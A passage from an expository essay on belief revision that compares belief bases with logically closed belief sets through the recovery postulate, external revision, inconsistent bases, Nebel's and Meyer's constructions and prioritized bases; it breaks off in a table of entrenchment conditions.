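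Isaac Levi's coin example has the same structure. Someone believes that a coin was tossed (c) and that it was tossed and landed heads (h), and wants to consider whether it would have landed heads if tossed. A natural way to do this is to remove c and then restore it. With a belief set, c → h survives the removal, so restoring c also restores h, and the person concludes that the coin would have landed heads. With a base that lists c and h, removing c also removes h, because h implies c. Restoring c doesn't restore h, so the question rightly stays open.

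In a third case, a person believes that George is a criminal and a mass murderer, and then receives information that makes her give up both beliefs. If she later learns that George is a shoplifter, it follows that he is a criminal, and under the recovery postulate she must also conclude that he is a mass murderer.

Recovery still has serious defenders because it stops a reasoner from discarding too much. AGM's other five basic postulates for contraction allow her to discard every belief except the tautologies whenever she gives up any belief. Hansson proposed core-retainment as a weaker and more plausible way to prevent this. For closed sets, it lets the reasoner drop a belief q when contracting by p only if some belief set K′ ⊆ K doesn't contain p but would contain it after expansion by q. But on a belief set, core-retainment implies recovery, so it isn't weaker. As with remainders, p →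 q never helps to imply p, so core-retainment requires the reasoner to keep it, and q returns when p is added back. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that this result should restore our confidence in recovery, since it is hard to find another way to express the idea that beliefs with no part in implying p should stay.

The result can equally count against belief sets. Core-retainment makes us keep "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" because this sentence did not help imply that she had a child. But the reader believed it only because she believed in the son, and she no longer does. If merely derived beliefs deserve no protection of their own, the mistake is applying the postulate to a closed set. Core-retainment does no harm on the base {p, q}, which does not contain the conditional. Similarly, Booth and Meyer report that relevance is equivalent to recovery for belief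 sets, given closure, inclusion and vacuity, whereas for bases it prevents needless losses without requiring all losses to be reversible.

Glaister (2000), in *Recovery Recovered*, defends the postulate by arguing that a speaker's intention in withdrawing a belief is often more complicated than it first appears, and that the conflicts with recovery vanish once we correctly identify the withdrawn beliefs. In the Cleopatra example, this would mean that someone who discovers that her source is a novel withdraws everything she took from it, including the link between having a child and having a son, whereas the formal example has her contract only by p ∨ q. This is persuasive for Cleopatra, where the friend's remark discredits the whole book. It fits the coin example less well, because nobody has discredited anything and the thinker removes only the toss, to ask what would follow from it.

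Hansson returned to these defenses in *Recovery and epistemic residue* and reached a compromise. He held that recovery is reasonable for closed sets as an idealization, meaning a useful oversimplification rather than a standard that reasoners should try to meet.

Nobody has found a satisfactory replacement for recovery that works on belief sets. André Fuhrmann proposed in 1991 that when a person drops a sentence from her base, she should also lose whatever she believed only because of it. This handles the Cleopatra example correctly, but the condition requires a base, because a belief set doesn't record which beliefs depend on which. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied *severe withdrawal*, which keeps a belief q after giving up p only if q is more entrenched than p. It avoids recovery but can force someone to give up unrelated beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,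 a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up the more entrenched belief means losing the other too, and if they are equally entrenched, giving up either means losing both. The encyclopedia's July 2026 revision still lists as an open problem how to define a plausible contraction on belief sets that doesn't satisfy recovery.

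Closure alone doesn't guarantee recovery. The language must also be able to express the conditionals that bring lost beliefs back. Booth and colleagues consider a reasoner who believes the Horn consequences of {p → q, q → r} and gives up p → r. One permitted result keeps only the Horn consequences of p → q, and adding p → r back doesn't restore q → r. In full propositional logic, the reasoner would have kept "if q, then p or r", which together with p → r implies q → r. Horn logic can't express that sentence. Booth and colleagues therefore describe Horn belief sets as a hybrid, closed under consequence but similar to belief bases in how they contract.

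Recovery affects contraction but makes no difference to revision. Revising a belief set by ¬p means contracting by p and then adding ¬p. Since ¬p implies p → q for every q, adding it restores any of these conditionals that the contraction removed. Booth and Meyer point out that AGM contraction and severe withdrawal lead to the same revisions when they use the same ordering of models. A theorist could therefore give up recovery and still have to treat Abe and Bob alike whenever they share a belief set and an ordering.

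### Adding first or removing first

AGM revision makes room for the news before adding it. Applied to a base, Hansson calls this *internal revision*:

A ∗ p = (A ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p}

He also reverses the two steps, which gives *external revision*:

A ∗ p = (A ∪ {p}) ÷ ¬p

During internal revision, the reasoner temporarily has no view about p, whereas during external revision her base temporarily implies both p and ¬p. Hansson argues that external revision is an intuitively plausible way to change one's mind. People sometimes accept a surprising report and only afterwards work out which of their older beliefs it undermines.

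External revision is impossible for belief sets. Suppose one reasoner has the belief set Cn({p, q}), another has Cn({p, ¬q}), and both learn ¬p. If they add ¬p first, each belief set expands to the set of all sentences. The two reasoners now have the same belief set, so removing p must leave them with the same beliefs about q, although they disagreed about q and ¬p has no bearing on it. With the bases {p, q} and {p, ¬q}, adding ¬p gives {p, q, ¬p} and {p, ¬q, ¬p}. Removing p from these leaves {q, ¬p} and {¬q, ¬p}, so each reasoner keeps her view about q.

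The order can make a difference for bases, even though the reasoner has the same options either way. If p is consistent, every remainder of A ∪ {p} with respect to ¬p contains p, because adding p to a set that doesn't imply ¬p gives a consistent set. These remainders are the remainders of A with p added. But in external revision, the reasoner has already added p when she chooses among them, so she can choose differently.

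Suppose again that her base is {a, a → b}, the one about the device. She might learn that the voltage is not 5 volts (¬b), or that the voltage is not 5 volts and smoke is coming from the device (¬b ∧ s). Each report is consistent with either old sentence alone, but not with both. In internal revision, the remainders are {a} and {a → b} in both cases, so she must give up the same sentence each time. In external revision, the remainders are {a, ¬b} and {a → b, ¬b} after the first report, and {a, ¬b ∧ s} and {a → b, ¬b ∧ s} after the second. Because these pairs differ, she may give up the rule after the first report and the belief that the device is OK after the second, as the smoke suggests. A defender of internal revision can reply that anyone who sees why the smoke matters also believes that devices that are OK don't smoke, and that if she listed this belief, the two reports would conflict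 with different parts of her base.

External revision also has a constraint: it must give the same result for any two bases that become identical once the new belief is added. For example, adding ¬b to {a, a → b} produces the inconsistent base {a, a → b, ¬b}, so external revision by ¬b must give the same result for both bases. Internal revision contracts the two bases before adding ¬b, so it may drop a → b from one and a from the other. Each method therefore permits something that the other excludes.

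### Inconsistent bases

External revision depends on differences between inconsistent bases. Oveisi and colleagues compare {p, ¬p, q} with {p, ¬p, ¬q}. Both are inconsistent, so they have the same closure, but contraction by p turns the first into {¬p, q} and the second into {¬p, ¬q}. A person with contradictory beliefs about the ferry can therefore keep a definite belief about the bridge.

These two bases are logically equivalent by definition, so they are another equivalent pair that calls for different revisions. They are harder for a semantic theory to explain away than Abe and Bob were, because adding sentences to an inconsistent base, including people's reasons for their beliefs, never changes what follows from it. Dalal's procedure can't be applied, since the old beliefs have no models. Katsuno and Mendelzon's R4 requires that all inconsistent knowledge bases give the same result after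 the same news.

Hansson's operation of *consolidation* repairs an inconsistent belief base by contracting it by a contradiction. From {p, ¬p, q}, the remainders are {p, q} and {¬p, q}. A selection function can keep p, keep ¬p, or leave p open by selecting both remainders, and q survives in every case. Closing the base under logical consequence produces the set of all sentences, and consolidating that set is useless. With two atoms, its remainders are the four belief sets that are each true in exactly one model, and the set retains no information about the person's original beliefs to guide the choice among them.

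A reasoner can also take in new information p by adding it to her base and then consolidating, which does not protect p as external revision does. If p conflicts with older beliefs that she values more, she drops p.

Someone who prefers belief sets can answer that the AGM theory was never meant to cover people with contradictory beliefs. Hans Rott, whom Garapa and Reis quote, describes its reasoners as "ideally competent regarding matters of logic", people who accept all the consequences of their beliefs and make sure these are consistent. The problem doesn't arise for such reasoners, but it does for a person who has heard two conflicting reports and not yet decided between them, and the belief-set theory gives her no useful guidance.

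Belief bases distinguish inconsistent states only by how those states change. Until the person with {p, ¬p, q} removes the conflict, for example by consolidation, her belief set contains every sentence, including ¬q. If someone asks her about the bridge before then, the theory gives no better answer than AGM does.

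## Which sentences count as basic beliefs

Hansson's postulates apply once somebody has written down a base, so they don't determine whether Abe's base should be {p, q} and Bob's {p, p ↔ q}. Logic doesn't determine this either, because the two bases have the same consequences. A base is meant to list the beliefs that a person holds independently of others, but "independently" could refer to where a belief came from, whether the person would keep it after losing the others, or whether she actually accepts it, and these readings give different bases.

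### Where the belief came from

*Semantic Belief Change* (Meyer 1999) retells Hansson's example of a town with two hamburger restaurants on a public holiday. You meet someone eating a hamburger and conclude that at least one of the restaurants is open (p ∨ q). Then you see lights in the first restaurant and conclude that it is open (p). You later learn from a sign on its door that it is closed and the lights are on for the cleaners. You should still believe that one of the two is open, so it must be the second. If you had seen the lights but not the person eating, you would have no view about the second restaurant.

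The bases {p, p ∨ q} and {p} have the same consequences, but p ∨ q belongs in the first because the hamburger is evidence for it independent of the lights. The same test supports Abe's and Bob's bases if Abe has Ms. Smith's testimony and Bob doesn't, and it supports {a ∧ b} if a single witness vouched for both claims.

But a base records only sentences, not their sources. Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, mentions a malfunctioning measuring instrument as a typical reason for giving up beliefs. Suppose a reasoner lists "the water is at 30 degrees" because a thermometer showed it, and then learns that the thermometer is broken. A broken thermometer may happen to be right, so the news doesn't contradict the sentence, and she adds the news and keeps the belief. To get a sensible result, she would have to list what the thermometer showed and the assumption that it works.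 The temperature would then be a derived belief. Abe's q would also become derived once he listed Ms. Smith's statement and her honesty. If we apply the test strictly, few of the sentences in the standard examples remain basic.

The test also doesn't settle how finely to divide the information from a single source. If someone learns a thousand facts from one history book and lists them as one long conjunction, a single wrong date would make her give up all of them. If she lists them separately, she keeps the other 999 even when the error shows that the author made things up. She should give up only the wrong date if the author made a slip and all the facts if the author is a fraud, but neither list allows both responses.

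### What would survive

We could instead test whether a belief is basic by asking whether a person would keep it if she gave up others. If they gave up p, Abe would keep q, while Bob would keep p ↔ q but not q. "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" fails the test because nobody would go on believing it after giving up the belief that Shakespeare wrote the play.

A conjunction a ∧ b entails both a and b, so it cannot survive the loss of either. The useful test is whether each conjunct would survive the loss of the other. If both would, the base should list a and b separately.

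This test usually gives the expected answers, but it can't justify them. Abe's base was supposed to explain why he should keep q after learning ¬p. If q is in his base only because he would keep it, the explanation is circular. The base then just summarizes how Abe is disposed to change his mind, which AGM already represents with a selection function. The test also doesn't distinguish good dispositions from bad ones. If someone keeps believing that the voltage is 5 volts after losing her only reason for thinking so, that belief passes the test.

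### What the reasoner accepts

Levi distinguishes what a person believes from what her beliefs commit her to, which suggests a third way to pick out the base. We could include only the sentences she actually accepts and derive her other commitments by logical closure.

But people also accept conclusions they have drawn. By this test, someone who has worked out the device's voltage has to list it as a basic belief, and then keeps believing it after learning that the device is defective.

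The test also removes the difference between Abe and Bob. Suppose Abe notices that the party and Ms. Smith are on the same side and accepts p ↔ q, while Bob works out that she will vote for the subsidy and accepts q. Both now have the base {p, q, p ↔ q}, whose remainders with respect to p are {q} and {p ↔ q}. After learning ¬p, simple base revision leaves both men without a view about the vote, although neither has new evidence about it.

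The base {a ∧ b} would hardly ever occur, because anyone who accepts "a and b" normally also accepts a and b separately, so her base is {a, b, a ∧ b}. Simple base revision treats this base exactly like {a, b}, since a remainder contains a ∧ b if and only if it contains both a and b.

So acceptance is too broad a test for basic beliefs, and commitment is broader still, since it covers the whole belief set.

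### Foundations and coherence

Philosophers have a related dispute about what justifies beliefs. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, contrasts the coherence theory, under which a belief's history doesn't matter, with the foundations theory, under which people should keep track of their justifications and accept no belief without one.

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) defends an approach usually associated with the foundations theory. Doyle's 1979 program, a *reason maintenance system*, stores beliefs with the reasons for them. Each reason consists of a conclusion, a list of beliefs that must be present and a list of beliefs that must be absent. The program holds a belief exactly when a non-circular chain of satisfied reasons leads to it. In the device example, belief a has a reason with no conditions, and belief b has a reason that requires a. If a user withdraws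 the reason for a, the program drops both beliefs, or only a if a voltmeter has given b a second reason.

The program can therefore store b explicitly and still treat it as derived. In a belief base, every sentence counts as basic, which is why accepting a conclusion caused trouble for Abe and Bob.

Gilbert Harman objected to this approach because people rarely remember their reasons, and he argued that a person may go on believing something until she has a special reason to stop. Gärdenfors objected to the effort of keeping track of reasons, and also argued that the beliefs at the bottom of a chain of reasons need not be more valuable than those that rest on them. Doyle replied to Harman that a program can have a standing reason for each belief, which holds unless something has directly challenged that belief. If b has such a reason, it survives the loss of a. The same program can therefore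 follow either theory, depending on which reasons a user enters.

Gärdenfors also argued that a coherence theory can represent reasons without storing them if it ranks beliefs by entrenchment. Suppose someone believes that it is raining (r) and that Oscar is wearing his hat (h), and then gives up r. Since r is equivalent to the conjunction of r ∨ h and r ∨ ¬h, she has to give up the less entrenched of these, or both if they are equally entrenched. If she gives up r ∨ h, she also has to give up h, which implies it. This suits someone who thinks that Oscar wears the hat only because of the rain. If she gives up only r ∨ ¬h, she still believes that he is wearing it. Her view of Oscar is like Bob's view of Ms. Smith in the first case and like Abe's in the second.

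Gärdenfors hoped to define reasons in general from such rankings. Under one definition, due to Spohn, a belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. Doyle points out that this fails when a belief has two independent reasons. Someone may believe p ∨ q because she believes p and also because she believes q. If p and q are equally entrenched, she can give up either one and keep p ∨ q, so by this definition neither is a reason for it. Gärdenfors acknowledged that, under this definition, beliefs can also be reasons for each other in a circle.

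Doyle left open whether either theory could fully reproduce the other. Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved that the two are mathematically equivalent. Whether Abe and Bob should respond differently therefore depends on the reasons or preferences we attribute to them, not on which theory we choose.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson rejects the common assumption that belief bases go with the foundations theory and belief sets with the coherence theory. People make this assumption because a base separates basic from derived beliefs, whereas the beliefs in a logically closed set all seem to support one another. But a closed set that contains "Paris is the capital of France" also contains "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France". When coherentists say that all our beliefs help to justify the others,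 they hardly mean beliefs like the second, which we hold only because of the first.

In *Providing foundations for coherentism*, Hansson and Olsson (1999) prove that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing a person's beliefs as a logically closed set. They suggest that the coherence relevant to justification holds among beliefs that are not derived, so a coherentist also needs something like a belief base.

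"Basic" can mean two things. For a foundationalist, a basic belief needs no support from other beliefs. In a belief base, a basic belief only has to be more than a logical consequence of the others. Belief bases therefore only seem to conflict with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which describes coherentism as making no distinction between basic and derived beliefs. Bob's belief that Ms. Smith votes with her party may rest on dozens of beliefs about her career, and a coherentist can still include it in his belief base.

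Neither kind of set captures coherence in the ordinary sense. Hansson considers someone who believes that he posted a letter to a colleague in Buenos Aires and that the colleague has read it. He can't coherently stop believing that he posted it and still believe that the colleague read it, unless he gains some new belief about how it got there. But the second belief doesn't logically imply the first, so both AGM contraction and base contraction allow this. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that no theory can succeed if it uses only a person's beliefs and the logical relations between them. They say it must also include her arguments for those beliefs, some of which further information can defeat. Their criticism targets theories like AGM, but it applies equally to a bare list of basic beliefs.

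### Badly written bases

Revising a base can go wrong if nothing guarantees that it was divided into sentences in the right places. Gärdenfors gives the example of a database with four sentences: all European swans are white, the bird caught in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Suppose the bird turns out to be a goose. Revision removes the second sentence, and the database still contains the information that the bird comes from Sweden. But the person who entered the data might just as naturally have written "the bird caught in the trap is a Swedish swan". Revision would then remove that whole sentence, including the information about the bird's origin, which nobody has questioned.

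The base {a ∧ b} has the same problem. Nebel's advice to put the premises in the right form beforehand is sound, but it needs a standard for the right form. Of the tests above, only the test of sources gives a standard that isn't circular, and it often doesn't settle how to divide a premise. A canonical form such as prime implicates would split the sentence about the swan automatically, but it would also turn Bob's base into Abe's.

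A base can also give too little weight to derived beliefs. Myers and Smith (1988), in *The Persistence of Derived Information*, argue that some conclusions should persist even when part of their justification no longer holds. Suppose a parcel is on a cart and the cart is in the hall, so the parcel is in the hall. Someone then moves the parcel to the floor beside the cart. If the base contains only the sentences "the parcel is on the cart" and "the cart is in the hall", removing the first also removes the conclusion that the parcel is in the hall, although it is still there.

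Myers and Smith consider changes in the world, so their argument bears more directly on update than on revision. If we learn instead that the parcel was never on the cart, we lose our only reason to think it is in the hall, and we are right to give up that conclusion. The list is the same in both cases, so we need to know why the sentence about the cart was removed to tell whether to remove the conclusion too.

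### Reading the list as evidence

Meyer replies by stating explicitly what the division into sentences is supposed to mean. Theories of revision usually start from a reasoner's preferences among possibilities. Meyer asks where those preferences come from and proposes extracting them from an *infobase*, a finite list of sentences that the reasoner obtained independently, each from a different source. Revision then takes three steps.

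1. For each model, count how many of the listed sentences are true in it, ignoring tautologies. The higher the count, the more plausible the model.
2. Believe whatever is true in all the most plausible models of the news.
3. Replace each listed sentence that no longer holds with a weaker one, so that the list matches the new beliefs, and add the news.

For the news ¬p, only the two models in which p is false matter.

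| Infobase | True sentences if only q holds | True sentences if neither holds | After learning ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| [p, q] | 1 | 0 | q is true |
| [p, p ↔ q] | 0 | 1 | q is false |
| [p, p ∨ q] | 1 | 0 | q is true |
| [p ∧ q] | 0 | 0 | no view about q |

The first two rows are Abe's and Bob's, and the third is the restaurant example. If a appears twice in an infobase, it counts twice because two separate sources are assumed to have reported it, so the double counting is less arbitrary than it looked earlier.

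The last row shows that Meyer's method still loses b when someone with [a ∧ b] learns ¬a. If she only gives up a without learning that it is false, the method replaces a ∧ b with a → b, so she recovers b if she later accepts a again. Hansson's contraction would leave nothing. But a → b already follows from ¬a, so keeping it doesn't help when she learns ¬a. Weakening a sentence instead of deleting it, which ontology engineers call axiom weakening, therefore doesn't preserve the belief that the bird came from Sweden. This is defensible if, as Meyer assumes, each listed sentence stands for a single report, because that report has turned out to be false. If the clerk had joined two reports, the list was wrong and needed correcting.

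Meyer allows more than one way to weaken sentences. Suppose someone with [p, q, r] gives up p ∧ q and keeps r. She can replace both p and q with p ∨ q, which Meyer links to the foundations theory because r has no influence on the new sentences. Or she can replace p with p ∨ (q ∧ r) and q with q ∨ (p ∧ r), where r does influence the new sentences. Meyer links this choice to the coherence theory. Both lists have the same consequences, and Meyer doesn't consider either choice the correct one.

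They lead to different results later, though. Suppose she next learns that r is false. With the first list, she still believes only that p or q is true. With the second, the two long sentences reduce to p and q, and the model in which both are true makes more of the list true than any other model in which r is false. She therefore believes p ∧ q again, although she gave it up earlier and has had no new evidence for it. This counts in favor of the first choice.

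Meyer calls the proposal a first approximation. Counting sentences treats all sources as equally reliable, and few people have beliefs that each come from a single source. But the assumption that each sentence has a single source explains why the division into sentences should matter, because the division is then evidence about where the information came from. Nebel takes a similar view in his 1992 paper, which focuses on the fact that we consider one set of sentences "more valuable or justified" than another that is logically equivalent. Doyle would let the choice of basic beliefs change with the purpose of the reasoning.

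If the sentences matter only as evidence of sources or values, a defender of belief sets can put the same information into the selection function. The base is then a convenient way to record preferences, and we should depart from it when we know that it records them incorrectly.

Nebel's example of a legal code is a stronger case for valuing the sentences in themselves. Parliament enacts particular provisions, and when it repeals one, it matters whether a rule was in that provision or another, regardless of why legislators divided the text that way. Alchourrón and Makinson studied changes in legal codes before working with Gärdenfors on the theory of belief sets.

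## Reproducing base revision with preferences over a logically closed set

In AGM theory, Abe and Bob can share a belief set and still respond differently to the same news because they prefer to keep different beliefs. Abe would rather keep q (Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy), and Bob would rather keep p ↔ q (she will vote for it exactly when the party supports it).

Whether AGM allows this depends on how we define ∗. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a function that assigns a new belief set to each pair of a belief set and an input. If Abe and Bob share one such function, they must get the same result, since both start from Cn({p, q}) and learn ¬p. But we can also hold K fixed and let ∗ depend only on the input. Abe and Bob can then have different functions on K, so Abe can end up believing q and Bob ¬q. Each of the eight postulates involves only one K, so both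 functions can satisfy all of them.

We could also give each person a private function of both K and the news. This lets Abe and Bob respond differently to the same news, but it doesn't let Abe's response to that news change over time unless K changes. If he comes to rely on the party line more than on Ms. Smith's word while K stays the same, he should respond as Bob does, but his function would still return its old answer. The preferences therefore have to belong to a person at a particular time, and a belief base is one source of them.

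### Why the closed set is not enough

If Abe closes his base under consequence and then applies simple base revision to the result, he ends up with Cn({¬p}) and has no view about the vote. The ferry example showed this with models, but we can see why it happens by looking at the sentences themselves.

Let the news α contradict K, and let β be any old belief that α doesn't imply. Since K contains ¬α, it also contains the weaker sentence ¬α ∨ ¬β. This sentence doesn't imply ¬α, because α can be true while β is false. Some remainder therefore contains it, and together with α that remainder implies ¬β. Simple base revision keeps β only if every remainder implies it together with α, so it drops β. The same argument applies to every old belief that α doesn't imply, so only Cn({α}) remains.

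In Abe's case, the sentence that defeats q is p ∨ ¬q, "the party will support the subsidy or Ms. Smith will vote against it". He believes it only because he believes p. But closing the base gives it the same standing as q, and when he learns ¬p, the two together imply ¬q.

### Preferring remainders that keep more of the base

Nebel showed in 1989 how to avoid this while still revising the closed set. Let A be the base and K = Cn(A). His selection function compares the remainders of K by the sentences of A that they contain. It selects a remainder unless another one contains all the same sentences of A and at least one more.

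For Abe and Bob, K is Cn({p, q}), and its remainders with respect to p are Cn({q}) and Cn({p ↔ q}).

| Base | Listed sentences in Cn({q}) | Listed sentences in Cn({p ↔ q}) | Remainders selected | After learning ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | q | none | Cn({q}) | q is true |
| {p, p ↔ q} | none | p ↔ q | Cn({p ↔ q}) | q is false |
| {p, p → q} | p → q | p → q | both | no view about q |
| {p ∧ q} | none | none | both | no view about q |

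Simple base revision gives these same results. The third row has the form of the device example. Although the rule makes no reference to reasons, it drops the conclusion because the two remainders tie. Nebel concludes that a theory of revision doesn't need reason maintenance as a separate component.

For contraction the match needs one adjustment, because partial meet contraction on a belief set always satisfies recovery and contraction on a base usually doesn't. Suppose someone with the base {a, a → b} gives up b. Nebel's version of base contraction keeps whatever both remainders, {a} and {a → b}, imply. They have only tautologies in common, so adding b back restores nothing else. Nebel therefore adds a clause to the result of contracting A by p:

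p → (the conjunction of all the sentences in A)

In the example, this clause amounts to b → a, so adding b back also restores a. Nebel proves that, with this clause, contracting a finite base gives exactly the same beliefs as partial meet contraction of its closure with his selection function.

Like recovery, the clause makes no difference to revision. But Nebel thinks it is useful for databases, where a user may want to undo a deletion.

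The theorem shows that a theory of belief sets can reproduce the effect of the stored sentences if we add a preference among sets of sentences. This contradicts the conclusion of Ginsberg, and of Fagin and his colleagues, that a theory of revision must work on the stored sentences themselves. The theorem also implies that simple base revision satisfies all six basic postulates for a fixed K, as well as Superexpansion.

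### Ranking models by the sentences they make true

The same preference can rank models directly. Model m *beats* model n if every listed sentence true in n is also true in m, and at least one listed sentence is true in m but not in n.

| Model | True sentences from {p, q} | True sentences from {p, p ↔ q} |
|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | p, q | p, p ↔ q |
| only p true | p | p |
| only q true | q | none |
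| neither true | none | p ↔ q |

The news ¬p rules out all but the bottom two rows. On Abe's list, the model where only q is true ranks above the one where neither p nor q is true, so he believes q. On Bob's list the order is reversed, so he believes ¬q. Unlike Meyer's method, this one doesn't count sentences, so a model that makes three listed sentences true doesn't rank above one that makes a single different sentence true.

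This agrees with simple base revision because the unbeaten models of the news are exactly the models in which the news and some remainder are both true. For any model of the news, the listed sentences true in it form a collection consistent with the news. It is a largest such collection, and so a remainder, exactly when no model of the news makes all of those sentences and another listed sentence true, which means that no model of the news beats the original one.

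The philosopher David Lewis (1981) proved this in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*. His example of a counterfactual is the claim that a person would find a penny if he looked in his pocket. Whether this is true depends on facts such as whether the pocket contains a penny. One kind of theory uses the facts to order possible worlds by how little they differ from the actual one. The other kind, *premise semantics*, takes facts as premises and removes some until the rest are consistent with the "if" clause. The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1981) developed a theory of this second kind in *Partition and Revision*, in which the conclusion must follow however we remove the premises. Her theory is the same as simple base revision, except that it is about counterfactuals.

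Kratzer met the same problem with closure. Lewis reports that she showed that if every fact counts as a premise, the theory can't distinguish among the worlds where the "if" clause is true. The theorist has to choose the premises, and the results depend on how those premises group information. Items in the same premise are kept or given up together. An item that has a premise to itself can be given up without affecting anything else, while an item that occurs in several premises is hard to give up.

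Lewis also proved that every ordering of the relevant kind, even one that leaves some worlds incomparable, comes from some list of premises. For each world k, the list includes a premise that is true in exactly k and the worlds closer than k. With finitely many atoms, a similar construction works for belief revision, so simple base revision can reproduce any AGM revision of a given belief set if we are free to choose the base.

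Different lists can lead to the same revisions. One of Lewis's examples, translated into sentences, is the pair {p, q} and {p ∧ q, p ∨ q}. On either list, the model with both atoms true ranks above all the others, and the model with neither true ranks below them. Someone who lists p ∧ q and p ∨ q therefore responds to any single piece of news as Abe does. The lists differ in how they treat the two models where exactly one atom is true. These models tie on {p ∧ q, p ∨ q} because the same listed sentence is true in both, but they are incomparable on {p, q} because a different listed sentence is true in each.

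### The postulate that fails

Simple base revision can violate Subexpansion, the last of the eight postulates, because models can be incomparable. Nebel's counterexample is the base {a, b ∧ c, a ∧ b ∧ d, a ∧ d}. We can read it as four messages about a dinner: Ann is coming; Bea and Carl are coming; Ann, Bea and Dan are coming; Ann and Dan are coming.

Suppose the host learns that not all four guests are coming, ¬(a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ d). The message about Bea and Carl can stay with the message about Ann alone, but not with either message that mentions Dan. The remainders are:

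- {a, b ∧ c}, which together with the news means that Ann, Bea and Carl are coming without Dan;
- {a, a ∧ b ∧ d, a ∧ d}, which means that Ann, Bea and Dan are coming without Carl.

She believes that Ann and Bea are coming, along with exactly one of the other two.

Now suppose that she learns instead that Ann and Carl are not both coming, ¬(a ∧ c). The message about Bea and Carl is now incompatible with every message that mentions Ann. The remainders are:

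- {b ∧ c}, which means that Bea and Carl are coming without Ann, and leaves Dan open;
- {a, a ∧ b ∧ d, a ∧ d}, as before.

She no longer knows whether Ann is coming.

Subexpansion forbids this pair of responses. The report about Ann and Carl implies the weaker report that not all four are coming, so learning it is equivalent to learning both. The stronger report is also compatible with what she believed after the weaker one, and adding it to those beliefs would rule out Carl and leave Ann, Bea and Dan. Subexpansion therefore requires her to conclude at least this when she hears the stronger report directly.

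The set {b ∧ c} is worse than {a, b ∧ c}, but we can't compare either with {a, a ∧ b ∧ d, a ∧ d}, because neither contains it or is contained in it. If {a, b ∧ c} had tied with the set of three messages, {b ∧ c} would have ranked below that set, and the host would have dropped {b ∧ c}. We can't infer this when the sets are merely incomparable.

In 1989 Nebel called the disadvantage "very subtle", but a more ordinary case in his 1992 chapter makes it look less subtle. Someone assumes that parents are married, that people who live alone are bachelors, and that people who wear a ring are married or dandies. She meets a man who is a parent, lives alone and wears a ring. She must give up either the assumption about parents or the one about living alone, so she concludes that he is married or a dandy. If she also knows that he is not a dandy, we would expect her to conclude that he is married,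 and Subexpansion requires it. Simple base revision does not give this conclusion, because the assumption about living alone is now a remainder by itself, even though it conflicts with both of the others.

Lewis's discussion of incomparable worlds suggests a defense. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker ruled out incomparable worlds, while John Pollock allowed them. Lewis argues that the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because we can treat one incomplete ordering as several complete orderings among which speakers haven't chosen. We can treat a base's incomplete ordering the same way. If we fill in the missing comparisons in every possible way, each completed ordering gives a revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and simple base revision keeps exactly what these revisions agree on. The host's responses then look like those of someone who hasn't decided which messages to trust. But agreement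 among complete orderings is a disputed standard. Swanson, in *On the Treatment of Incomparability in Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics*, argues that the approach Lewis endorsed makes counterintuitive predictions about a class of examples.

Nebel saw another drawback to losing Subexpansion, which he thought was needed to derive an *identity criterion*. This criterion says that if learning α would make a person believe β, and learning β would make her believe α, then revising by α and revising by β have the same result. Nebel added that it was hard to find an example in which violating this criterion led to obviously bad results.

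Simple base revision never violates it. Suppose that β is true in every unbeaten model of α, and α in every unbeaten model of β. Let m be an unbeaten model of α, so β is also true in m. If some model of β beat m, then some unbeaten model of β would beat m too. But α is true in that model, so a model of α would beat m, which contradicts our choice of m. Every unbeaten model of α is therefore an unbeaten model of β, and the converse follows by the same reasoning. This proof uses only the facts that beating is transitive and that there are finitely many models.

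This agrees with a theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon, which Creignou, Ktari and Papini restate in *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*. According to the theorem, revisions based on orderings that leave some models incomparable satisfy R1 to R5 and two replacements for R6. One replacement is Nebel's identity criterion, and the other requires the conjunction of the results of revising by α and by β to imply the result of revising by α ∨ β. Simple base revision satisfies all of these except the part of R4 that requires equivalent bases to have the same ordering.

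### Priorities

A person can reduce the number of incomparable cases by saying which sentences matter more. In a *prioritized base*, each sentence has a level, and several sentences can share the same level. To revise, she takes as many sentences from the top level as are consistent with the new information, then adds as many as possible from the next level, and so on. If she has more than one way to do this at some level, she follows every option and keeps what they have in common.

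In the example of the suspect without a tan, the investigator ranked the rule about tans first, the sunshine second and the swim last, so she keeps the first two and concludes that the suspect lied. If she ranked the sunshine and the swim equally, she could keep either but not both, so she would believe only that exactly one of the two statements was true.

Priorities also help when Abe and Bob have added their conclusions to their lists and so share the base {p, q, p ↔ q}. If Abe puts q above p ↔ q and Bob does the reverse, each gives his original answer.

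Nebel (1991), in *Belief Revision and Default Reasoning*, turns a prioritized base into a ranking of the whole belief set K. Sentences in the base keep their level, and sentences that are only derived from it go to the bottom. He calls any such ranking, whether or not it comes from a base, an ordering of *epistemic relevance*. To compare two remainders of K, we look for the highest level at which they differ. One remainder is better if, at that level, it contains everything the other does and something more. The selection function picks the remainders that no other remainder improves on.

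Nebel proved that this gives the same results as revising the prioritized base. He also proved the converse, that every revision from a relevance ordering is a prioritized revision of some base. If the language has finitely many atoms, the base can be finite, because it needs only one sentence from each class of equivalent beliefs. These revisions satisfy every postulate except Subexpansion, which some of them violate.

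### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors and Makinson had already proposed a ranking of sentences, called *epistemic entrenchment*, that guarantees all eight postulates. In this ranking, p ≤ q means that q is at least as hard to give up as p, and p < q means that q is harder to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions that the ranking must satisfy.

| Condition | In plain words |
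|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r. |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. |
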